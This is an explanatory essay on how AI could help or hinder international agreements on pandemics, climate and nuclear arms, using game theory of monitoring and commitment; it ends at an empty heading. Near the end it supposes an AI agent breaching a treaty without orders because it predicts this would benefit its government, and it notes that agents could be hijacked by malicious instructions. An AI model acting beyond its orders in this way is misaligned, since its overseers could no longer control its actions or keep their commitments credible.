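# How AI Affects International Cooperation on Pandemics, Climate Change and Nuclear Weapons

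## Why countries struggle to cooperate on shared catastrophes, and where AI enters

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or ruin a large part of humanity, such as a severe pandemic, extreme climate change or nuclear war. No government can remove any of these dangers alone, and no higher authority can order governments to act together. Protection therefore depends largely on agreements that each state can choose to join, follow or leave. At the end of 2026, the agreements on all three dangers are weak, unfinished or gone.

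Artificial intelligence (AI) could ease some of the difficulties of international cooperation and aggravate others. Image-recognition systems can search satellite pictures for missile silos or methane leaks faster than human analysts can. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can write, translate, summarise and act on instructions, and can help a small delegation work through a long draft treaty overnight. Other AI systems can produce a convincing photograph of a violation that never happened. Governments also compete over AI itself as a source of military and economic power.

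### The collective action problem

An example with invented numbers shows the basic difficulty. Ten equal countries share an atmosphere. Each can make a cut in pollution that costs it 1 unit and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. The cut is worth making because its total benefit is 3, but the country that makes it spends 1 and gets back only 0.3, a loss of 0.7.

If all ten countries make the cut, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. If one stays out while the other nine make the cut, it receives 2.7 and gives up nothing. Staying out leaves a country 0.7 better off whatever the others do, so ten governments that each look after their own interest all stay out and end with zero, when each could have gained 2. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the cuts to others. A country that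 benefits from the others' cuts without making its own is free riding.

Real governments can cooperate somewhat more easily than this example suggests. They differ in size and in how much they stand to lose, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they can retaliate later against free riders. Game theorists have worked out when the threat of retaliation is enough to sustain an agreement. The example also assumes that safety depends only on the total of every country's efforts, which is true of only one of the three dangers.

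### How the three risks differ

Climate change does fit the example. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is released, so safety depends on countries' combined efforts, and a large emitter that drops out offsets some of what the others have done. The United States is the second-largest emitter today and the largest in history, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the United Nations Environment Programme's yearly assessment, estimates that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will add about 0.1°C of warming this century. The small effect of even such a large emitter's withdrawal shows why no country feels that its own effort is decisive, although many such decisions together are decisive.

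Containing an outbreak often depends on the weakest country instead. If one health system misses a new virus for a month, the virus can reach the world's airports, and extra laboratories in Geneva or Atlanta do little to make up for that month. In the preamble to its Pandemic Agreement, the World Health Organization, or WHO (2025), calls unequal development in the control of disease "a common danger". Free riding takes a different form here. The weakest country may be perfectly willing and simply lack the money. Richer countries have good reason to pay for its surveillance, but each would rather that another rich country paid. (Other parts of pandemic defence have other structures. One laboratory that finds a vaccine can in principle serve everybody, provided its owner shares.)

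Nuclear restraint depends on a few rivals. *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (AP, 2026) puts the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 warheads each and China at more than 600. Most other countries can do little about the outcome. Having so few parties should make a bargain simpler, but a country that disarms while its rival cheats may lose a war, which is far worse than the money a country loses by cutting emissions while others cheat. AP also noted that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

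### What the agreements require

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a climate pledge every five years, each stronger than the last, and to pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it. Parties must also report every two years under the enhanced transparency framework, the agreement's rules for how countries report and how others review the reports. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025) describes these duties in detail. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement is legally binding and in force, with 194 parties as of 27 January 2026, according to the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) page *The Paris Agreement*. The United States ceased to be a party that day.

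The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, requires parties to plan for detecting outbreaks as far as their resources allow. Under its system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement is not in force, because countries cannot sign it until they finish the PABS annex, and it then needs sixty ratifications. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the target for finishing the annex.

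New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to a later update to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Neither arsenal has had a legally binding limit since then. Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks at a November 2026 summit in Shenzhen but set no timetable.

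### Four obstacles, and what AI might do to each

**Disagreement about facts.** Governments will not share a burden if one of them denies it exists. President Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", and the United States sent no delegation to the 2026 UN climate summit (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*). AI could help by estimating emissions or storm damage from data that no single government controls, so that delegations start from the same numbers. It could deepen the disagreement through synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or documents that AI generates or alters. Once fakes are common, a guilty government can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which is known as the liar's dividend. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is sincere. Where disbelief suits a government's energy policy, better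 data may not change its position much.

**Difficulty in reaching a bargain.** Countries that accept the same facts can still fail to agree on who does what and who pays. The countries in dispute at COP31, the climate summit in Antalya, all accepted that the climate is warming, yet the summit ran longer than any before it and ended without adopting its main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed pact, which contained no clear language on curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance, while many developing countries objected to indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

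The pandemic talks had a similar split. The United States and the European Union wanted ambitious duties to monitor for disease, and African governments resisted on grounds of cost and fairness, according to the Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025). Poorer countries asked for money to carry out the new duties and never got a full answer. Language models might help by searching for deals that leave every party better off, which is slow work for people when there are nearly two hundred parties and dozens of unresolved paragraphs. AI also creates a danger through issue linkage, in which countries tie separate subjects together in one negotiation. If two powers quarrel over advanced chips or AI models, either can hold up climate or nuclear talks to gain leverage.

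A government may refuse an agreement it likes because it fears the others will cheat without being detected. Monitoring and verification both address this fear, but people often confuse them. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party has kept its obligations.

A dispute over a possible Chinese nuclear test shows that monitoring can work even when verification is impossible. In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. The international network that monitors for nuclear explosions had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the size at which the network can identify explosions, equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said that the data alone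 could not establish the cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but the test-ban treaty that would allow them is not in force.

States often avoid the need for inspectors by relying on national technical means, their own satellites and other remote sensors. AI could make these much more useful by sifting more images and signals than analysts have time for. But sensors cannot get around the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also expose military weaknesses. New START addressed this by letting an inspector choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, while the host country kept them covered so that the inspector learned little beyond the number. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the procedure.

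Military AI makes the fear worse because states cannot monitor software the way they monitor nuclear weapons, by photographing silos and counting warheads. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, points out that states guard their AI capabilities so closely that rivals cannot judge one another's intentions, and argues that this secrecy "fuels worst-case assumptions".

**Lack of enforcement.** Even a breach that everybody can see may go unpunished. The Pandemic Agreement requires its planned review mechanism to be "non-punitive", and WHO's secretariat has no authority to order any country to do anything. Countries can also leave agreements easily. The United States left the Paris Agreement after giving a year's notice. It has since given a year's notice that it will leave the 1992 climate convention that underlies Paris, and the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of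 America* (2026), lists that exit as taking effect on 27 February 2027.

Countries struggle to cooperate partly because of a commitment problem. A country cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later have reason to break, and other countries know this when they decide whether to rely on it. The usual remedy is a self-enforcing agreement, which no party gains by leaving. AI might help if software carried out part of a promise automatically, for instance by releasing a payment as soon as agreed sensors confirm that a forest is still standing. This is speculative, and a government that owns the bank account can presumably still stop the payment by closing the account.

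AI also poses a more immediate risk. Garcia warns that AI in nuclear command systems could produce false alarms, shorten the time leaders have to think, and weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. Any of these would damage strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. States also have less reason to trust each other's promises of restraint if leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to keep them. Garcia bases the warning on how AI systems fail in situations unlike their training data, not on any nuclear incident.

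### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about AI and cooperation rest on very different kinds of evidence. Some rest on theoretical models of rational governments, which can establish whether better information is enough to sustain an agreement under stated assumptions. Real governments may not meet those assumptions.

In experiments, researchers can randomly give some pairs of negotiators an AI assistant and compare their deals with those of pairs without one. This isolates the assistant's effect well, but only in a small setting. Volunteers bargain for an hour over small stakes, and unlike governments, they have no parliament to answer to and no army. Simulations, in which computer models or language models play the part of states, cost even less but are even less like real diplomacy.

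Tests of monitoring systems measure accuracy, which can mislead because even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of violations and 99% of innocent sites, and it scans 10,000 sites, of which 10 hide a violation. It will find nearly all 10, but it will also flag about 100 innocent sites. More than nine in ten of its alarms will be false, so someone still has to verify them.

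Negotiating records are the only source on real outcomes, but the causes of those outcomes are hard to separate. Since 2015, projected warming by the end of the century has fallen from 3.7–4.8°C to 2.6–2.8°C, and the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions gives the Paris Agreement much of the credit. Some of the fall would have happened anyway as solar panels and batteries became cheaper, but nobody can measure how much because nobody can observe a world without the treaty.

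The measurements also shift. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in its 2025 report to changes in method. When its 2026 report found the outlook worse, Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) put the deterioration at 0.3°C, while Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) put it at 0.1°C. UNEP's 2025 estimate was a range, 2.3–2.5°C, and the two articles probably compared the new figure with different ends of it. If an effect this large is so hard to measure, an AI tool's contribution to one round of talks will be even harder to measure.

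An accurate monitoring tool is not by itself evidence of more cooperation, because governments must also accept its output, judge that it shows a breach and penalize the violator, and potential violators must expect this in advance. New START had inspections, data exchanges and satellites on both sides, but it still broke down after Moscow, according to the United States, refused to let inspectors in. It is not clear that better sensors would have saved it. Good evidence that AI had increased cooperation would be a government accepting a limit it had previously refused, or keeping one it was about to abandon, because it trusted the new tool's output.

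## Theory of monitoring and when better information helps agreements

### How much detection an agreement needs

Game theorists can calculate how good monitoring has to be for fear of retaliation to deter a country from cheating. Suppose two rivals agree to limit their missiles, and each year of the agreement is worth v to each of them. A country that cheats gains an extra g that year. If the other side detects the cheating, which happens with probability p, the agreement ends for good. Each government values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit now, where d is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient governments.

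If the agreement survives, its future years are worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). A cheat loses that sum with probability p. Cheating therefore does not pay if g is no larger than p × dv/(1 − d), which rearranges to:

p ≥ g(1 − d)/(dv)

With v = 1, g = 3 and d = 0.9, the agreement's future is worth 9, so a one-in-three chance of losing it cancels a gain of 3. The threshold is about 0.33, and monitoring that misses two violations in three is good enough. Patience matters a great deal here. At d = 0.95 the threshold falls to about 0.16, and at d = 0.8 it rises to 0.75, with the same sensors throughout. (The formula covers secret cheating only. Better detection does nothing about a country that free rides openly.)

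False alarms make the problem much harder. Suppose the monitoring system also flags an innocent country in 5% of years, and a false alarm ends the agreement just as a true one does. An honest country now expects the agreement to collapse after about 20 years anyway, so it has less to lose by cheating. It also faces some risk of punishment whether it cheats or not, and only the extra risk from cheating deters it. If f is the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes:

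p ≥ g(1 − d)/(dv) + f(1 + g/v)

In the example, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the detection threshold from 33% to 53%. Each percentage point of false alarms requires four more points of detection, so if f is above one in six, even perfect detection is not enough. An AI system that raised detection from 55% to 65% but doubled false alarms from 5% to 10% would cause this agreement to fail, because the threshold would rise to 73%. Real governments usually ask questions before they abandon a treaty. This milder response makes false alarms less harmful but also deters less.

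Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, gives a more general result that does not depend on this particular punishment. The gain from cheating is at most the square root of the product of patience, d/(1 − d), detectability, and the variance of the parties' payoffs. For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, detectability is (p − f)²/[f(1 − f)]. With p at 0.53, raising the false-alarm rate f from 5% to 10% cuts detectability from about 4.9 to 2.1. The variance term implies that when evidence is noisy, payoffs have to vary even while everyone complies, so an agreement can deter cheating only if it sometimes punishes the innocent.

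Faster information does not always help either. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that when monitoring is imperfect and the parties are patient, receiving accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder. Judging a year's evidence together separates cheating from bad luck better than making twelve monthly judgments, any of which might trigger a punishment. Hourly AI alerts may help warn of an attack, but they are probably a poor basis for judging compliance.

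Better monitoring can leave an inspector less certain that a suspicious reading means cheating. O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, explains that a rival who faces a good detector rarely dares to cheat, so a suspicious reading is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is cheating. A reading that is four times as likely from a cheating country as from an honest one should raise that estimate to 80%. With a better detector, the reading might be ten times as likely from a cheating country, but if deterrence has lowered the inspector's initial suspicion to 10%, the reading raises it only to about 53%. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived a related paradox in which governments use verification technology less often as it improves. The number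 of violations a monitoring system finds is therefore a poor measure of how much good it does.

### The transparency–security trade-off

All of these calculations ignore the harm that revealing information can do to the country that reveals it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this harm to explain why governments usually refuse to let inspectors in. In its model, one state might arm and another wants to monitor it. The first state can allow inspections, or it can stay closed and leave the second to rely on spies and satellites. Inspections make secret arming easier to detect, but they may also help the monitoring state win a war or an arms race.

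Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter secret arming, but so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If a small amount of access exposes a lot, no level of access meets both requirements. This is a commitment problem, because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors saw. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could safely grant whatever access was needed. Their main model has no false alarms, and they acknowledge that frequent ones would make agreements harder to sustain.

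"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections could have put Saddam Hussein in danger, because the office that concealed the programmes also protected him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have shown how far its stocks had run down. It did accept limits on battleships, which nobody could build in secret.

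In the early 1980s, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning intermediate-range missiles stalled over an American proposal to verify the ban through inspections "anytime, anywhere." The United States eventually decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. American negotiators then suggested access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

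This is good evidence that officials in very different settings worried about the trade-off and changed their terms because of it, but three chosen cases cannot show how often the trade-off was the decisive obstacle. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off. I think this claim is less well supported, since the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam as well as disarm him.

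### Three tests of a monitoring technology, applied to AI

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) asks how much a new monitoring technology improves monitoring that needs no consent, whether the inspected state can control what the technology collects, and how it affects concealment.

AI is fairly well suited to unilateral monitoring, which doesn't require the monitored country's consent. Countries already photograph their rivals' bases by satellite, so using the pictures to check a treaty exposes nothing new. AI could help intelligence agencies follow mobile missiles or pick small nuclear tests out of seismic records. Vaynman cautioned that image classifiers fail unpredictably on unfamiliar data. This objection is probably weaker now because AI has improved so much since 2021, but treaty violations are still rare, so there are few examples to train on.

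The second test is what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which means that the inspected state can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit holds. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution passes easily. A human inspector is harder to control, because nobody can stop the inspector from noticing and remembering other things. AI is harder still. To prove that a program ignores everything except banned missiles, the monitoring state would have to disclose how the program works, which could reveal methods it uses elsewhere in its armed forces. Even the developers of a neural network cannot fully explain its outputs.

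Keeping AI out of the inspection does not remove the problem, because a rival can still use AI to combine an apparently harmless detail with information from other sources. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a government must also consider what future systems might infer from data its rival stores today. Daley is writing about limits on AI development, but the argument applies equally to data about missiles. More capable AI therefore makes this objection stronger.

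AI can help violators hide their activities by fabricating images or by disguising objects so that a classifier misidentifies them. Researchers have made a classifier misread a street sign by putting a few stickers on it. When violations are easier to hide, the other side needs more intrusive inspections. AI might also help states protect legitimate secrets, which would make inspections easier to accept, but Vaynman expects it to help violators more.

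Vaynman's overall verdict is "agreements less likely" for AI and "agreements more likely" for small satellites. The detailed argument about AI is more mixed, because AI should make agreements easier where satellites and other remote sensors are enough for monitoring, and harder where inspectors have to enter sensitive sites. Vaynman reasoned from the technology's properties, since AI was not an explicit part of any arms control monitoring regime at the time.

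An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to the inspected state and requires 0.6 units of transparency, each of which reduces its security by 12. The total loss is 7.2, so the state signs. If AI analysis lets the rival learn more from every inspection and raises the loss to 20 per unit, the total is 12 and the agreement fails. If AI also improves unilateral monitoring, so that inspections need to supply only 0.3 units, the total falls to 6 and the agreement is possible again. If violations became easier to hide, the agreement would need more transparency. At 0.9 units and the original loss of 12 per unit, the total would be 10.8 and the state would refuse.

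Whether the agreement is worth signing depends on the need for inspection multiplied by the cost of inspection, and AI is likely to change both. If the cost is 20, the need must fall to 0.5 or less for the agreement to be worth signing. Nobody has measured either number for a real treaty.

The risks of transparency also differ among the three global dangers. A satellite can measure a methane plume without revealing much of military value, but biological facilities are far more sensitive. Daley notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality and biodefence.

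### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

The obvious way to avoid the trade-off is to build monitoring tools that reveal only whether a state is complying. An information barrier is a device placed between the sensor and the inspector. It receives a detailed measurement but displays only an answer such as "permitted" or "banned". The INF sensor worked similarly. But both sides find such a device hard to trust. The host fears that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show "permitted".

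A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything beyond the fact that it is true. In a standard illustration, a host says that two sealed boxes contain the same number of marbles but will not reveal the number. The host prepares two bags, each supposedly holding enough marbles to bring a box up to 100. The inspector chooses at random which bag to pour into which box, then counts the marbles in each box. If the claim is true, both boxes contain 100 every time, and the inspector never learns how many were there originally. If the numbers differ, the host has to guess the inspector's choice in advance and will be caught half the time. A host that lies in five independent rounds has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection. Researchers have tried to apply the same idea to nuclear warheads.

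Privacy-preserving computation extends the idea to data. Two governments could, for example, feed encrypted records into a joint calculation that shows both whether a total exceeds an agreed limit, without either seeing the other's records. Unlike with an ordinary AI analysis, they can agree beforehand on exactly which information the calculation will output.

These methods can considerably reduce the drawbacks of transparency, but they verify only what the parties submit. A proof that two boxes match does not rule out a third box in another building. Daley adds that a well-designed zero-knowledge protocol limits what its own messages reveal, but cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer by combining the result with other sources. Repeated answers can also leak information. A government that learns every week whether a rival is above or below a limit gradually learns the rival's schedule.

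Daley therefore wants the parties to test in advance how much information a monitoring system leaks when it is queried repeatedly, and to let the inspected side audit what the system collected. Vaynman suggests that rivals develop AI monitoring tools together from the start, because neither would believe the other's assurances about a finished tool. Coe and Vaynman consider a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Such a monitor would avoid the trade-off in principle, but the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspection body in Iraq, so other states have reason to doubt that a monitor would stay neutral.

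### Three inspections or seven

No technical method can determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this when they tried to ban all nuclear tests in the early 1960s. American officials believed that seismic signals alone could not distinguish some underground explosions from earthquakes, and wanted to inspect a few suspicious sites each year. Soviet officials replied that each country's own instruments were sufficient. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes Khrushchev's later offer of two or three inspections a year as "a political concession".

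The United States repeatedly changed the number of inspections it wanted under a nuclear test ban. It suggested 20 in 1960, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy later told Khrushchev in a letter that the United States had cut its request from between twelve and twenty to between eight and ten, and by February 1963 it was asking for seven. That April, Britain and the United States proposed what was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

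The earlier formula helps show what they were arguing about. Suppose there are ten suspicious tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and an inspection always reveals the truth. Three inspections chosen at random have a 30% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 70% chance. With v = 1 and d = 0.9 as before, three inspections deter a country that would gain up to 2.7 from a secret test, and seven deter one that would gain up to 6.3. Seismologists can estimate the number of suspicious tremors, and better analysis could reduce it. If there were only five, three inspections would have a 60% chance of finding the test. But it takes military and political judgment to decide how much the Soviet Union would gain from a secret test and how large a risk of missing one the United States should accept.

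The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, reports that members of the Kennedy administration disagreed over how many inspections were necessary for a test ban. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted, but the government still wanted seven.

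Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban could always point to something the instruments might miss. For instance, a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which was physically possible, though nobody knew how practical it was. Better analysis of seismic data by AI would have answered some of these objections, but determined opponents would probably have found others.

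The Soviet Union had concerns beyond seismology. According to TIME, Moscow said in 1961 that the West wanted inspections only to send "NATO spies" into the country. Kennedy told Khrushchev that he did not fully understand why inspections caused such difficulty. American officials misread Iraq's resistance to inspectors in much the same way thirty years later.

### What past treaties show about verification

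Governments have often signed arms control agreements with little or no formal verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight provisions. Others relied on consultation or on states' own reports. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, the most of any decade, and none in the 2000s.

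Governments can still monitor an agreement that has no oversight provisions, as they did the interwar limits on battleships through spies and press reports, and the trade-off gives them a reason to prefer this, so the 40% figure is less alarming than it looks. The drop after the 1990s matters more because it shows that better technology is not enough. Satellites and computers kept improving, yet governments made only two new agreements with independent verification in the 2010s, one of them New START. The analysis came from a two-day research sprint, so I would treat its categories as a first pass.

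Verification is also hard to reduce to a single number. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements in *Trust but Quantify* on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. Their tool lets users change the weight of each feature and see how the ranking of treaties changes.

A more basic problem with using these datasets to judge AI is that they contain only agreements that governments signed. They cannot show whether better monitoring would have led to agreement in the many cases where negotiations failed or never began.

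Researchers also disagree about what leads states to accept strong verification. Wan and colleagues think it requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which catalogues about 225 agreements since 1713, argues that trust is unnecessary and that uncertainty can help. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If a new leader or unrest in the rival country makes it less sure, an agreement becomes worth the risk, provided monitoring is intensive. The INF Treaty fits this account, since Americans were arguing about whether Gorbachev's government intended to cooperate, and Soviet advisers were trying to work out what Reagan's domestic troubles meant. If Vaynman is right, better monitoring will help most when political change has made a rival's intentions uncertain, and very little when each side is convinced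 the other will cheat.

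## Theory of commitment and whether AI could solve collective action problems

Better monitoring can make governments more willing to trust each other's promises, but it cannot make a reluctant government promise anything. The economic theory of environmental treaties suggests that countries that openly stay out of an agreement are often a bigger problem than those that join and secretly cheat. Several writers have proposed that AI could help by letting governments bind themselves in ways they cannot today.

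### Three members out of a hundred

Suppose 100 identical countries face a shared danger. Each can make a contribution that costs it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them contribute, each gains 100 minus 2.5, or 97.5. Yet only three countries will sign an agreement to contribute, even though everyone can see who contributes and every country that signs keeps the agreement.

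The reasoning follows Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), which assumes that the members of an agreement choose whatever is best for them as a group. Two members would each give up 2.5 to receive 2, so they would do nothing. Three members would each receive 3 and gain 0.5, so they contribute. If one of the three left, the other two would stop contributing and the country that left would lose its gain of 0.5, so it stays. A fourth country would net 1.5 as a member, but it already receives 3 outside the agreement without contributing.

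Membership therefore settles at the smallest whole number above the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it gives each country. (If each of ten countries could contribute at a cost of 1 and give every country a benefit of 0.3, four would join.) With three members, the world gains 292.5, about 3% of the 9,750 it would gain if every country contributed.

Raising the cost of a contribution makes the agreement larger but less worthwhile:

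| Cost of contributing | Members of the stable agreement | Gain to each country if all 100 contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 97.5 |
| 49.5 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 |

Barrett concludes that countries can sustain worldwide cooperation only when they gain little from it. The obstacle is "free-rider deterrence, not compliance enforcement", so even perfect monitoring leaves the agreement at three members.

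The threat of later retaliation does not sustain a larger agreement. All 100 countries could declare that if any one stops contributing, the rest will stop for good. But once one country has dropped out, the other 99 get 96.5 each if they keep contributing and nothing if they carry out the threat. Since they can meet and talk, they will presumably keep contributing. Barrett also considers a milder punishment, in which the offender makes amends by contributing while the others pause. In a group of three, each of the others gets 1 during the pause and would get only 0.5 by forgiving at once, so the threat is believable. In a group of four, each would get 1.5 by forgiving at once, which is more than the 1 from pausing, so the threat is not believable.

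Each of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties chooses its own target and can join without contributing much, so the agreement's size does not make it a clear counterexample. Barrett's model also treats countries as identical, though real ones differ. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews later models with unequal countries, including one in which large stable agreements form only if they include countries that add little to the common effort.

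### Promises that depend on other promises

The result changes if countries can bind themselves in advance. Suppose each can adopt an irrevocable rule to contribute only if the other 99 countries have adopted the same rule. If all 100 adopt it, each gains 97.5. If one country does not adopt it, the others do not contribute and that country gains nothing. Full cooperation is now an equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing only its own choice.

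*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how players can commit to cooperating through computer programs. Two players each submit a program that will choose between cooperating and defecting, and each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they are not. If both players submit this program, neither has reason to switch, because the other's program would then defect. The players therefore cooperate even in a single encounter, with no later chance to retaliate. Tennenholtz extended the method to any number of players and showed that it can support a wide range of outcomes, provided each player gets at least as much as it could if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

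*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proved a more general result for two players and outlined how it extends to more than two. Commitment is voluntary in this model, since each player can decline to commit and play the original game. The paper also addressed the problem that conditional promises can be ambiguous or impossible to keep. If 100 countries each promise to contribute "if the others do", they keep their promises whether they all contribute or none of them does. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. The paper avoids these problems by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the action that results from it.

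National laws could make countries' conditional commitments binding without AI. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each parliament pass a law offering emission cuts if total global cuts reach a certain level. In the paper's example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne for every two cut globally, up to ten a year. Three other countries each offer to cut eight if the global total reaches at least 30. The offers add up to 34, so all four laws take effect at once, without a treaty.

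When several outcomes would satisfy the laws, the mechanism selects the one with the largest cuts, which removes the ambiguity between everybody acting and nobody acting. It also doesn't require every country to take part. But a parliament can usually repeal laws it has passed. Heitzig and colleagues accept that the scheme depends on how binding the laws are, and their simulation assumed full compliance.

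### How conditional promises fail

Full cooperation is only one of the equilibria in the 100-country example. Universal refusal is another, because one country's conditional offer changes nothing if the other 99 have all committed to refuse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves more generally that any equilibrium in fixed actions remains an equilibrium when players submit programs instead. This is probably the least serious of the difficulties, because a country loses nothing by making a conditional offer that nobody takes up. Kalai and colleagues also think that parties who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to settle on the same contract.

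Renegotiation is harder to deal with. If one country refuses, the rule requires the other 99 to give up 96.5 each, and they would much rather amend it. Requiring unanimous consent for amendments would not stop them, because the country that refused would gladly consent to a new rule that let it off. The threat works only if nobody can change the rule, even when every country wants to.

A country that expects the others to forgive it for staying out has a reason to commit first. If it binds itself to stay out before the others have adopted any rule, their best response is to form an agreement among the remaining 99, and the country that stayed out gets a payoff of 99 instead of 97.5. The next country can then do the same. Barrett notes that when countries choose one after another, the early ones all stay out and only the last few sign. With these numbers, the first 97 would stay out and the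 last three would contribute, the same outcome as with no commitment technology. Fast, irrevocable commitments help only if countries make them together, or if countries make conditional offers before others commit to staying out.

### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

Kalai and colleagues left open where real commitment devices would come from. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes one such device, an AI agent that carries out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. As governments hand more of their work to such agents, more compliance with the treaty would be automatic, and rivals would need fewer intrusive inspections. The paper focuses on treaties about AI but suggests the method could extend to trade, environmental and alliance agreements.

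An AI agent that serves its government but is not constrained by law might breach a treaty without orders if it predicts that the breach would help the government. Other governments could not tell this from a deliberate violation, so even an honest government would struggle to make credible promises.

In the 100-country example, Barrett already assumes that every member complies, and the agreement still has only three members, so treaty-following agents would not enlarge it by themselves. They would help only if governments also let them decide whether to contribute, according to a conditional rule. The agents seem more useful between two nuclear rivals. Two countries can always sustain cooperation in Barrett's model, so the obstacle is more likely to be the fear that the other side will break the agreement.

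Even then, a government could keep a second, unrestricted set of agents or give the forbidden job to people. Nuclear obligations mostly concern warheads and missiles, which soldiers can move without AI. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that attackers could hijack agents with malicious instructions, and that developers still struggle to make AI systems obey constraints reliably.

### Automatic penalties

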